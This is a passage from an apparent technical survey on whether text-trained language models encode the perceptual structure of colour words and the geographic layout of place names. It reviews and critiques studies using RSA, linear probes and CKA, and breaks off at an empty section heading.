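Locke and Hume held that a person born blind could not acquire coherent knowledge of colours. Later work found that people born blind understand well which colours are alike, so some of this knowledge probably comes through language. A model trained only on text is a purer case because it has no other source of information. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested three such models, and most later work on the question starts from this study.

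### Chips, names and coordinates

The comparison needs colour words with known positions in a perceptual space. Abdou and colleagues derived these positions from the Munsell chart, a set of 330 colour samples, or chips, that covers the range of colours people see. For the Color Lexicon of American English, 51 people named every chip with a single word of their choice, using 122 different words in total. Each chip also has three CIELAB coordinates, which give its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The position of a word such as "olive" is the average position of the chips that people called olive.

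CIELAB is a good but imperfect reference. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) used ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision, who judged how different the colours in each pair looked. The average ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with CIELAB distance. A model that reproduced these human judgements exactly would therefore score 0.71 against CIELAB, not 1, or roughly 0.5 on Kendall's tau. The colour words below are a different set of items, so these figures are only a guide to how high a model could realistically score.

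### Eighteen words and 153 pairs

Abdou and colleagues kept the 18 words people had used most often, from "red" and "black" to "maroon", "lavender" and "aqua", which form 153 pairs. They tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. BERT and RoBERTa learn by filling in hidden words, and ELECTRA learns by spotting words that another model has swapped in.

They extracted each word's activation in three ways. Without context, the model received only the word, between the model's usual start and end markers. With random context, it received sentences that contained the word, taken from Common Crawl, a large collection of web text. With controlled context, it received 366 sentences per word, made by combining a list of objects with three templates, as in "the skirt is red", "i have a red skirt" and "the red skirt is there". The objects plausibly come in many colours, and every colour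 word appeared with the same objects. For random and controlled context, they averaged the word's activations over the sentences.

The similarity of two words in the model was the Pearson correlation between their activations. For CIELAB they converted the distance d between two words into a similarity with a formula from research on categorisation:

similarity = exp(−0.001 × d²)

A distance of 20 becomes a similarity of 0.67, and a distance of 50 becomes 0.08. The formula reflects the idea that beyond a certain distance two colours just look different, and moving them further apart changes nothing. It doesn't affect the results, though, because Kendall's tau, the measure used to compare the two matrices, depends only on ranks.

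They also trained a linear probe to predict CIELAB coordinates and report its selectivity in variance explained. The baselines were fastText vectors and vectors of pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two words occur near each other than chance would predict. Each PMI vector has one number for every word in the vocabulary. The table shows the results for the baselines and two of the models.

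| Vectors | RSA, best layer | RSA, mean of layers | Linear map, best layer | Linear map, mean of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no context | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| BERT, random context | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| BERT, controlled context | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| ELECTRA, no context | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| ELECTRA, random context | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| ELECTRA, controlled context | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
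| fastText | 0.23 | – | 0.72 | – |
| PMI, three window sizes | 0.11 to 0.17 | – | 0.70 to 0.72 | – |

With sentences as context, the best layers of BERT and ELECTRA match CIELAB better than chance (p < 0.01), but the match is modest. A tau of 0.24 means that, given two pairs of colours, the model and CIELAB agree on which pair is closer 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The scores for colour words presented without context are weaker evidence than they look. RoBERTa's best layer reached 0.33, the highest score in the study, and BERT's reached 0.16, but the average over layers was near zero for every model in this setting. The scores of BERT-large's 24 layers averaged 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The highest of 24 values with that spread would usually be about 0.19, so picking the best layer is enough to explain 0.16. RoBERTa's 0.33 is harder to explain this way, but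 it would need a test that accounts for choosing the best layer. Abdou and colleagues were not surprised by the low averages, since a model has probably never been trained on a colour word entirely on its own.

The comparison with fastText has the same problem. Abdou and colleagues conclude that pretraining a large model captures the structure of colour space "markedly better" than co-occurrence statistics do. That is fair for the PMI vectors, only one of which scored significantly above zero. But fastText, which has one vector per word and no layers to choose from, scored 0.23. When given sentences, BERT's best layer scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher, and its average layer scored lower. On this evidence, fastText's static word vectors capture the arrangement of colours about as well as BERT does.

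Much of the match also comes from broad groups of colours. For example, "violet" had one of the highest scores. In both BERT and CIELAB, its nearest neighbours include purple, lavender, pink and orange, and the words farthest from it include aqua, olive, black and gray. Abdou and colleagues found no consistent agreement on the order within such groups. The models probably separate purplish colours from greenish ones without placing lavender and violet correctly relative to each other.

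Larger models generally did better. With controlled context, the average score over layers was 0.04 in the smallest, 4-layer BERT, 0.09 in the standard 12-layer version and 0.19 in the large one. However, an 8-layer model scored slightly below a 4-layer one with activations of the same size. In preliminary tests, two models trained on images or video as well as text gave much the same results as the text-only models.

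### Why does the linear map score so much higher?

The selectivity of 0.75 and the tau of 0.24 can't be compared directly because they are on different scales. Probes can also score higher than similarity measures for general reasons, which a later section discusses. In addition, this probe gets a vector for each chip in an unusual way.

A language model has activations for words but not for chips, so Abdou and colleagues represented each chip by the average activation of the words people had used for it, weighted by how many people used each word. They then trained the map on some of the 330 chips and tested it on the others.

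Suppose everyone calls one chip red and another orange, while half call a chip between them red and half call it orange. The middle chip's vector then lies halfway between the vectors for "red" and "orange", wherever the model places those words. A linear map that places the two outer chips correctly will therefore place the middle one between them. This order comes from how people name the chips rather than from the model, because people disagree most about chips near the border between two colours.

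The same holds for all the chips together. Let e_t be the model's vector for word t, and p_it the share of people who gave chip i that name. The chip's vector is v_i = Σ p_it e_t, summed over the words. A linear map W then predicts its colour as

v_i W = Σ p_it (e_t W)

Here e_t W is the point in CIELAB where the map sends word t. Each activation vector has 1,024 numbers and there are only 18 words, so W can send the words to any 18 points unless their vectors are linearly dependent. The best predictions therefore depend only on the naming shares p_it. Without a penalty on large weights, BERT, fastText and 18 random vectors would all get the same score.

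The control task does not detect this. Shuffling the chips' coordinates breaks the links from colours to both names and activations, so anything the names contribute counts towards selectivity.

A baseline with random vectors would show how much of the reported selectivity comes from the naming data. The researcher would give each of the 18 words a vector of random numbers, average the vectors with the same naming weights and train the same map with the same penalty. If this baseline scored about 0.72, nearly all of the selectivity would come from the naming data, and the activations would add a few hundredths. If it scored 0.3, most of the selectivity would come from the activations. Another test would train the map without the chips mainly called "green" and then predict where green lies. Random vectors would not help with this prediction, because a random vector for "green" holds no information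 about how green relates to blue or yellow.

The published figures suggest that the naming data matter a great deal. BERT's activations without context had an average RSA score of only 0.01, but their average selectivity was 0.73, almost the same as with sentences. The PMI vectors also had low RSA scores, but their selectivity was at least 0.70. A measure of how colours are arranged in the model should have varied more across these cases.

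However, the average selectivity in the smallest BERT was only 0.58, and it varied widely between layers, so the vectors must have some influence on it. One way they affect it is through the penalty on large weights that Abdou and colleagues used. If a model's vectors for two very different colours are nearly identical, the map needs large weights to separate them, which the penalty discourages. The gap between 0.75 for the models and 0.72 for fastText may therefore reflect a real but small advantage.

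Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated part of the study but dropped the linear map because they considered that it distorts distances and easily overfits with so few colour words. The original selection rule gave them 20 words instead of the expected 18. They also replaced the templates with sentences that name no object, such as "This color is red", because objects may have typical colours. They used multidimensional scaling to look for the three-dimensional layout that best preserves the distances between the activations, and then only rotated, flipped, shifted and scaled the result. The layout from RoBERTa looked much like CIELAB, and so did one they made without any language, by counting which colours occur within four pixels of each other in photographs. They compared the layouts visually, using plots, and not with a similarity score.

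### Warm and cool colours

Abdou and colleagues found that, on average, warm colours such as red, orange and yellow match CIELAB better than blue and green do, in all the models and with both methods. They link this to a 2017 study in which Gibson and others found that speakers of many languages communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones. Their explanation is that the objects people care about tend to be warm in colour, while backgrounds tend to be cool. If people talk more precisely about warm colours, text may contain better information about them.

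They tested the link with surprisal, which measures how hard it is for a listener to guess which chip a speaker has named. Surprisal is low when the name narrows the choice to a few chips and high when it leaves many. The linear map tended to make worse predictions for chips with higher surprisal, but the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.17, which explains at most 3% of the variation in rank.

The naming data may explain this too. If everyone calls two chips "green", the chips get identical vectors, and the map has to predict the same colour for both. So predictions will be poor for any colour word that covers a large area of the chart, whatever the language model has learned. The map did worse on the chips most often called green or blue, as this would predict. RSA is less affected because it uses one point per word, so the warm advantage in the RSA scores is the better evidence.

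They then looked for properties of the words in Common Crawl that predict a word's RSA score. Words scored higher if they modified a wider variety of nouns, appeared in more varied grammatical roles, or more often directly modified a noun, as in "red car". How often a word appeared in statements like "the banana is yellow" did not predict its score, although such statements might seem the most direct way to learn about colour from text. These results come from the same 18 words measured in several models, so one or two unusual words could change them.

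Abdou and colleagues report that colour words common in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", match human perception less well, but it is unclear whether their result supports this. Their measure is low for words that tend to appear alongside the same other words, and its coefficient is negative. Taken literally, this would mean that words in fixed phrases match better. Either they reversed the sign of the measure somewhere or their interpretation is the wrong way round.

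### The order of hues

Eighteen words are too few to show whether a model captures the finer order of colours, such as the circle of hues. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) looked for this circle in an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns each text into a vector of 3,072 numbers. They used colour names from a large online survey, leaving out greyish colours, very bright ones and names taken from things such as fruits and gemstones. When they reduced the vectors to their three main directions of variation, the names formed a rough loop in the right order: red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red.

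The colours are in the right order around the loop, but the distances between them fit less well. Modell and colleagues compared distance along the loop with distance around the hue circle. They call a match "weakly plausible" for colours, whereas the same comparison for dates of the year gave a correlation of 0.97. A simple pattern of distances appeared only after they reduced the vectors to a few directions. The remaining directions often had clear structure of their own, which may partly explain why RSA scores for whole activations are low. A colour word's activation also reflects whether the word is common, literary or used for clothes, and these properties affect the distances.

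Models that process images show a similar pattern. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026), hues formed a closed loop in the right order, but their spacing was skewed towards the categories of language, with the hues that English speakers call green bunched together.

### Names such as "mysterious skyscape"

Most of the words discussed so far are ordinary colour words, but people also describe colours less directly. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idobro (2023) tested such descriptions in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, using 953,522 colour-name pairs from ColorNames, a website where anyone can name a colour. They scored each name for concreteness, using published ratings of words from 1 to 5, and for subjectivity, using a program that scores from 0 to 1. "Red pine brown" scores 4.3 for concreteness and "mysterious skyscape"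 1.9. The subjectivity scores are crude. "Mathematically perfect purple" gets the maximum of 1.0, presumably because it contains the word "perfect".

Loyola and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and T5, with fastText as the baseline, and measured the match with a linear map, RSA and a method based on optimal transport. The optimal transport method uses only the distances within each space to find the pairing of items under which those distances match best. The match was generally low and fell as subjectivity rose. FastText again did well. They suggest this is because it builds vectors from fragments of words, which may suit unusual names better than the other models' tokenizers do.

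In this study each name had one vector and one colour, so averaging over people's choices could not raise the linear map's score. The map's average score for BERT was 0.40 for names that contain a colour word and 0.38 for names that do not. These scores are about half of what Abdou and colleagues found for chips, as one would expect if averaging had raised their score. But the difference could also arise because names invented by website users are harder to place than "red" or "blue".

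The match was better among names with a common theme. Loyola and colleagues selected names for yellows that referred to taxis, bananas or the sun. The scores were 0.53, 0.74 and 0.81 for the individual themes, but 0.45 for all three together. Within a theme, most names share a word and differ in how they modify it. The models' activations reflect these modifications fairly well, but they are worse at reflecting how shades from different themes relate, such as a shade of banana and a shade of taxi.

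A second experiment tested whether models could compare colour names without being given colour coordinates. Each model saw several examples of the form "rotten meat red is darker than ripe red pepper", then had to rank 81 possible comparatives, such as "darker", "lighter" and "deeper", for a new pair. The correct answers came from matching the two colours to an earlier dataset of colour comparisons. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 for a correct answer ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. The models did surprisingly well, scoring between 0.68 and 0.88 in the yellow groups, and did about equally well on subjective and objective names.

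Loyola and colleagues infer that the models retain some structure for colours even where the match with colour space is poor. But the models might simply rank common comparatives first, whatever the colour names. If half of the correct answers were "darker" and half "lighter", a model that always ranked "darker" first and "lighter" second would score 0.75 without using the names. It would also score the same on subjective and objective names. It would do worse if the correct answers were more varied, so how impressive the result is depends on how often each comparative is correct. A useful baseline would rank the comparatives by how common they are, or give the model the same prompts with the colour names swapped at random.

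### Ten languages and six newer models

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, tested larger models that generate text: two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and PaliGemma 2, which also takes images. None is newer than 2024. Their main dataset has 8,521 everyday descriptions such as "dark green" in ten languages, more than half of them in English. A second has 21,364 more fanciful names in six languages, and a third has 122 Munsell chips. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a description and compared them with CIELAB using CKA.

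On the full data, the scores range from 0 to about 0.2. They are highest in the early layers and drop by about 80% towards the last layer, where the model predicts the next word. The Munsell chips scored higher, but there were only 122 of them, and CKA rises with fewer items. Loyola and colleagues therefore also drew random sets of 122 English descriptions, five for each model. The table compares these with a larger sample of up to 1,000 English descriptions.

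| Model | Best layer, up to 1,000 items | Last layer, up to 1,000 items | Best layer, 122 items | Last layer, 122 items | Position of best layer, 122 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 4.4 on average |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0 |

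Every score rises with fewer items, and most of the Munsell chips' advantage disappears. Scores still decline with depth in every model, but less steeply.

In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, three of the five models, the match with human perception peaks at layer 0 in all five random samples, although Loyola and colleagues describe it as peaking in intermediate layers. Layer 0 comes before any processing, so each token's vector does not depend on the other words, and the vector for "dark green" is just the average of those for "dark" and "green". In these three models, static word vectors therefore match human colour perception best. This fits the good results of fastText in the earlier studies, but not the idea that the models compute the structure of colour space as they process a description.

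Scores were much higher for descriptions that contained a basic colour term, one of the eleven most common colour words, such as "red", "green" and "gray". English descriptions with one had peak scores between 0.31 and 0.41, while those without one, such as "dull teal", peaked between 0.07 and 0.10. The paper puts the advantage at three to four times, though its figures are all close to four. Loyola and colleagues take this to mean that the models match perception mainly when the text names a standard category.

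Shared words could produce the same result even if the model's vectors held no information about colour. Averaging over tokens gives "dark green" and "light green" similar vectors because both contain "green", and their colours are also close in CIELAB. This would happen even if the vector for "green" were random. The effect would be smaller for descriptions without basic terms, which share fewer words. A random-vector baseline would help here too, this time with one random vector for each token. Any match it reached would come from people using the same word for similar colours.

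### Agreement between languages

Loyola and colleagues also compared the languages with one another by computing CKA between a model's activations for the same set of colours described in two languages. The average over pairs of languages was between 0.56 and 0.71 at layer 0, depending on the model, and between 0.29 and 0.56 at the last layer. The way the score changed between those layers varied. In Gemma-2-9B it fell from 0.62 to 0.13 halfway through the layers and then recovered to 0.47.

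They conclude that the models' arrangement of colours is partly the same across languages but does not match human perception. A model would learn similar patterns from text in different languages because people everywhere talk about colours in similar ways, not because the patterns reflect how colours look.

This may be right, but the contrast between 0.2 and 0.7 exaggerates the difference, because CKA's upward bias is much larger between two sets of activations than between activations and CIELAB's three coordinates. The Portuguese data contain only 159 different colours, so a comparison with Portuguese can use at most about that many. By the approximation in the previous section, two unrelated sets of vectors with 75 independent dimensions each would score about 0.33 on 150 items. This figure is only a rough guide, because the approximation is for dot products and Loyola and colleagues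 used a different kernel. Debiased CKA, or a baseline in which the colours are shuffled in one of the languages, would show how much of the agreement is not due to the bias.

The bias may also partly explain why the match with CIELAB and the agreement between languages were both higher in layers with a higher effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the activations use. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.99. Loyola and colleagues suggest that layers with a low effective rank can no longer keep fine distinctions. However, chance CKA scores also rise with the number of independent dimensions, so in small samples some correlation of this type would appear even without any real match.

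Even real agreement between the English and French arrangements could arise simply because speakers of the two languages group colours in similar ways. English speakers call a certain range of colours "green", and French speakers call much the same range "vert". If a model gave every word a random vector, the English descriptions with "green" would still be close together, and so would the French ones with "vert", so the two arrangements would agree.

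A study has to measure both naming and perception to show that an arrangement reflects naming. Igali and Shamoi (2026) did this for eleven models that process images in *Beyond Color Geometry*. They correlated each model's arrangement of the 330 Munsell chips with a description of colour categories with gradual borders, based on a survey of 2,496 people. They then used a partial correlation to remove what CIELAB distance could explain. In the two models trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, the correlation fell from 0.67 to about 0.46, so these models reflect the categories beyond closeness in colour. In one model trained on images with captions, it fell from 0.44 to about zero. The same test would suit language models because it can separate a match with colour names from a match with colour distances.

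### Do layers that match CIELAB better do better on colour tasks?

Loyola and colleagues trained linear probes on six tasks, such as telling warm colours from cool ones or bright from muted. On warm and cool colours, where guessing gives 50%, the best accuracy was 96.7% in Mistral, 95.0% in Llama and 90.8% in Qwen. Such high accuracy is compatible with a weak match to CIELAB. A basic colour term appears in 62% of the English descriptions, and a probe can get most of those right by learning that "blue" is cool and "red" is warm, even if blue is not placed closer to purple than to yellow.

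They also claim that accuracy is highest at exactly the layer where the match with CIELAB peaks, but their figures do not support this. The match peaks at layer 0 in all three models, while accuracy peaks at layer 6 in Mistral, layer 4 in Llama and layer 2 in Qwen.

The correlations between match and accuracy are also weaker than the headline result suggests. In Llama, on the fanciful names, CKA and accuracy on warm and cool colours had a correlation of 0.70 across layers (p = 0.035). But this was one of 120 correlations, covering four measures of match, five tasks and six combinations of model and dataset. Only 15 of them (12.5%) were significant, and about six would be significant by chance. Neighbouring layers are also not independent observations, which makes false positives more likely. The results are consistent with match and accuracy both being lower in late layers, but they do not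 show that a better match leads to better performance.

### Asking a model about colours

Newer models' answers about colour resemble people's much more closely than any of these activations resemble CIELAB. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs from a set of 14 colours. Its ratings correlated at 0.89 with human ratings and formed the familiar colour wheel. In the larger test by Kawakita and colleagues, which used 93 colours, GPT-4's correlation was 0.77, higher than CIELAB's 0.71.

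Kawakita and colleagues also tried to match the colours in two sets of ratings without using their labels, by finding the pairing that best preserved the similarities between colours. For people and GPT-4, this paired 91.4% of the colours correctly, compared with 11.8% for GPT-3.5, 4.3% for CIELAB and about 1% by chance. GPT-4's ratings therefore reflect fine differences between individual colours, which a high correlation alone would not show.

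Language affects the answers as well. Marjieh and colleagues had GPT-4 name the 330 Munsell colours in English and in Russian, which has separate basic words for dark and light blue. In Russian, GPT-4's most common name was the dark-blue word for 18 of the colours and the light-blue word for 33. For Russian speakers, the counts were 29 and 26.

These tests do not show how colour words are arranged inside the model. Both studies gave the colours as hex codes, such as #FF0000 for red, which specify how much red, green and blue a colour contains. A model can work out how similar two colours are from those numbers, which a word like "maroon" does not provide. Marjieh and colleagues also included three human ratings in each prompt as examples. Comparing GPT-4's answers with its activations would show whether it arranges colours similarly inside, but OpenAI has not released the model, so outside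 researchers cannot run RSA on it.

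## Are place names arranged in language models as places are on the globe?

Place names allow a stricter test than colour words. CIELAB only approximates how different two colours look, whereas anyone can calculate the distance between two cities. Researchers can also test tens of thousands of place names, compared with 18 words in the first study of colour. But places belong to countries, which complicates the test because a model can learn a lot about countries from text without learning where anything is.

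### Distance on a globe

The reference structure is great-circle distance, the length of the shortest route over the Earth's surface. For two places with latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and longitudes λ₁ and λ₂, it is

d = 2r · arcsin √( sin²((φ₂ − φ₁)/2) + cos φ₁ · cos φ₂ · sin²((λ₂ − λ₁)/2) )

where r is the Earth's radius, about 6,371 km.

Many studies treat latitude and longitude as positions on a flat sheet. This fails at the 180° meridian, where longitude jumps from 180° east to 180° west. Suva in Fiji (178° east) and Apia in Samoa (172° west) are about 1,150 km apart, but their raw longitudes differ by 350°. A flat sheet also stretches the far north and south, because one degree of longitude is 111 km at the equator but only 56 km at the latitude of Oslo.

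RSA avoids both problems because it can use great-circle distances directly. A probe has to predict coordinates, so one solution is to convert each place's latitude φ and longitude λ into three coordinates on a sphere: x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ and z = sin φ. The straight-line distance between two points increases with their great-circle distance, so both distances rank pairs of places in the same order.

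### Countries, languages and continents

Lisbon is about 560 km from Rabat and 7,700 km from Rio de Janeiro. But Lisbon and Rio share a language and much of their history, so texts about them have more words in common. A model that groups cities by language would place Lisbon near Rio, while one with an accurate map would place it near Rabat. Most cases don't separate language and location so clearly. French cities, for example, are close together and also share French names, laws and newspapers, so sorting cities by country already produces something that looks like a map.

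Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used a dataset of 39,585 places around the world and predicted the position of each test place as the average position of the training places in its country. These predictions explained 96% of the variance in latitude (R² = 0.96) and 97% in longitude (R² = 0.97), more than for any of the language models below. A probe could therefore predict places' positions accurately from activations that encode only which country a place is in. The probe would learn where the countries are from the coordinates in its training data, and the model would only have to distinguish between countries.

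This problem affects RSA less because RSA has no training step. Suppose a model separates cities into 100 countries with equal numbers of cities, but does not represent which countries are neighbours. About 99% of city pairs would be equally far apart in the model, and the RSA score would be low. Continents and language families are a bigger problem for RSA, because pairs of cities that share a continent or language family are a much larger share of all pairs than those that share a country.

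### Two measures that disagree

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, tested 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They put each name into short sentences such as "He lives in X" and averaged its activations over the last four layers. A linear probe learned to predict latitude and longitude from 80% of the cities, and they tested it on the rest. They compared its average error in kilometres with that of a control probe trained on shuffled coordinates:

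probe error reduction = 1 − probe error / control error

They also measured whether two cities in the same country have more similar activations than two cities in different countries.

| Model | Probe error (km) | Control error (km) | Error reduction | Cosine, same country | Cosine, different countries | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 6,870 | 50% | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| BERT base | 3,780 | 6,920 | 45% | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
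| BERT large | 3,077 | 6,911 | 55% | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| RoBERTa base | 4,148 | 6,894 | 40% | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa large | 3,686 | 6,903 | 47% | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 7,070 | 36% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Counting those from a more flexible probe, most errors were between 2,500 and 5,000 km. Paris and Moscow are roughly 2,500 km apart, so the probes usually placed names in the right part of the world but not the right country. Liétard and colleagues conclude that the models encode limited geographic information. Larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than smaller ones, but Word2Vec's static vectors did better than most of the models. With the flexible probe, they had the lowest error of all, 2,612 km.

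Raw cosine similarity is probably a poor measure for GPT-2's activations. This would explain why the cosine gap suggests that GPT-2 hardly distinguishes one country from another, even though the probe removed 36% of the control error. Timkey and van Schijndel found that a few dominant dimensions push all similarities in GPT-2's last layers close to 1. Two cities in different countries already have a similarity of 0.89, so the gap could not exceed 0.11. GPT-2's gap is about 9% of the largest possible gap, compared with 26% for BERT base and 36% for Word2Vec. Rounding makes the GPT-2 figure very rough, but by this measure Word2Vec's result is about four times GPT-2's, rather than 27 times. Standardising the dimensions first would have given a fairer comparison.

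The cosine gap also measures less than RSA does, because it ignores distance and would be the same if the model placed France next to Japan. A third test had a similar limitation. Its probe judged whether two countries share a border and was right for 81–87% of pairs, compared with about 50% for its control. Liétard and colleagues caution against testing only local relations on the basis of this result, since a model can do well on borders while its map is thousands of kilometres off.

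### A map in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, argued that the earlier models were too small. Their largest model, Llama-2-70B, is about 200 times the size of the largest in the 2021 study. They ran the names of cities, lakes, buildings and other places through the model, took the activation of each name's last token, and trained linear probes to predict the place's coordinates from it.

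They scored the probes with R² and proximity error. For each place, proximity error is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to its true location than its own predicted position is. A perfect probe scores 0 and a random one 0.5. They also trained probes without any places from one country, US state or New York borough, then tested them on the places left out.

| Places | Number | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B | Proximity error, 70B | Proximity error with region held out, 70B |
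|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

R² rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R² considerably. More flexible probes barely improved on linear ones.

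Gurnee and Tegmark raise the objection that the model might only have a separate feature for each country, and they test it by leaving countries out of the probe's training data. If the probe had only learned a position for each country, it would have no information about the missing ones. But it placed them in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map, though at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because features for larger regions would have the same effect. For example, a probe trained without Portugal can still place it near Spain if the model has a feature for Iberia or southern Europe.

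The tests within the United States and New York hold the country fixed. The US scores are high, but they could reflect which state a place is in, just as the world scores could reflect which country it is in. Within New York, the probe was only slightly better than chance on a borough left out of its training data.

Barenholtz repeated the world test with static word vectors and found that they explain about half of the variance. The table shows results on the same test places. The within-country correlation measures how well a probe positions towns relative to one another after removing each country's average.

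| Vectors | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation, latitude / longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, last token of the name before any processing | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.10 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
| Average position of the true country | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0 / 0 |

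The second row shows that the last piece of a name's spelling, such as "-shire" or "-grad", explains half of the variance on its own. Vocabulary also reveals location, since the GloVe vectors of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of western places to the names of American universities. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) gives a general reason why coordinates can be decoded linearly when a continuous variable governs which words occur together.

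A name like "Springfield" could refer to many places, which is a problem for word vectors, so Barenholtz also tested vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which are learned from the words and links around each article. Their R² was 0.79 for both coordinates, about the same as Pythia-2.8B's. But their median error was 2,448 km, about twice Pythia's 1,192 km and more than three times Llama-2-7B's 758 km.

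Most of that advantage comes from finding the right country. Replacing each of Llama's predictions with its average prediction for the place's true country raised R² from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. By this measure, the probe's predictions of where towns lie within their countries added more error than they removed.

But this underestimates what the activations contain. Differences between countries make up 96% or more of the variance, so training a probe on the whole world does little to make it accurate within countries. When Barenholtz removed everything that country membership could predict from Llama's activations and trained a new probe, R² fell to about zero, as expected, but the within-country correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Removing the structure shared with GloVe lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B therefore has some geographic information that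 neither country membership nor this set of word vectors accounts for. Large countries probably contribute most to these correlations, because their towns are furthest from the country's average location. Some of the information may be about states or provinces.

The hardest test left a whole continent out of the training data. All the probes then did worse than predicting the average position for every place. Llama-2-7B's had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. A linear probe has to predict far outside its training range here, so failure doesn't rule out a map. Still, the errors look as if they come from word associations. The median longitude error for Oceania was 148°. If the predictions were too far west, as is likely for places near the eastern edge of the map, an error of that size would put Sydney at about the longitude of Paris. That would make sense if the probe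 relied partly on similarities between Australian and British English.

### What the space neurons show

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for evidence that Llama 2 uses its geographic information. They found neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe and whose activity varies with a place's location. They consider such neurons "very strong evidence" that the model uses this information, because nobody trained the neurons to predict coordinates.

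They then switched off two of these neurons in Llama-2-7B, one at a time, and listed the ten contexts in Wikipedia text where the model's predictions worsened most. For the first neuron, all ten were about climate, and seven involved Köppen classification codes, such as "Aw" for a tropical savanna. For the second, most of the words the model had to predict were "Europe" or apparently the start of a phrase such as "Southern Europe". In a sentence about Mount Etna, the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its original value.

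This shows that the neurons affect words related to geography, but not that they work as coordinates. The first could be a neuron for tropical climates and the second a neuron for Europe, and both would correlate with latitude or longitude. The lists also include only the worst-affected contexts, with no comparison to randomly chosen neurons. In a different experiment, the researchers set a neuron linked to dates to a range of values, watched the predicted decade change and compared the result with nine other neurons. They did not report the same experiment for a space neuron. If such a neuron works as a coordinate, changing its value should move the predicted place east or north.

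### Newer models

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, ranked places without training a probe. For pairs of places at opposite extremes, they subtracted one place's text embedding from the other's and ranked other places along the resulting direction. With only two pairs and a Google embedding model, the ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.80 with true longitude and 0.62 with latitude. A direction defined by four names cannot be fitted to the position of every country, which is an advantage over probes, but the ranking can still score well just by putting the continents in the right order.

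Feuerstein and colleagues also asked whether longitude forms a loop. They divided populated places into three arcs and ranked the places within each arc separately. Tau was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.85 from Tokyo across the 180° meridian to Manhattan. They think this may point to a circular representation. But three separate lines need not form a circle, and the inputs included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so the order of countries could explain much of the result. RSA with great-circle distances would test all three arcs together.

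Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked at much smaller distances. They gave three recent models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B, the coordinates of Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London and asked for descriptions of the locations. Without further training, the descriptions from GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 scored worse than ones picked at random from other listings, and those from Gemma 4 scored only slightly better. The random descriptions had an advantage because they were written in the same style as the correct ones, but the result still agrees with the low scores for New York. These models seem to have little usable knowledge of which coordinates correspond to which part of a city.

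Training on the listings helped. Coordinates written as text worked best for places the models had seen in training, but a continuous vector for the location worked better for parts of the city left out of training. Good recall of individual places is therefore not enough to show that a model can fill in the gaps between them.

### All three methods on the same cities

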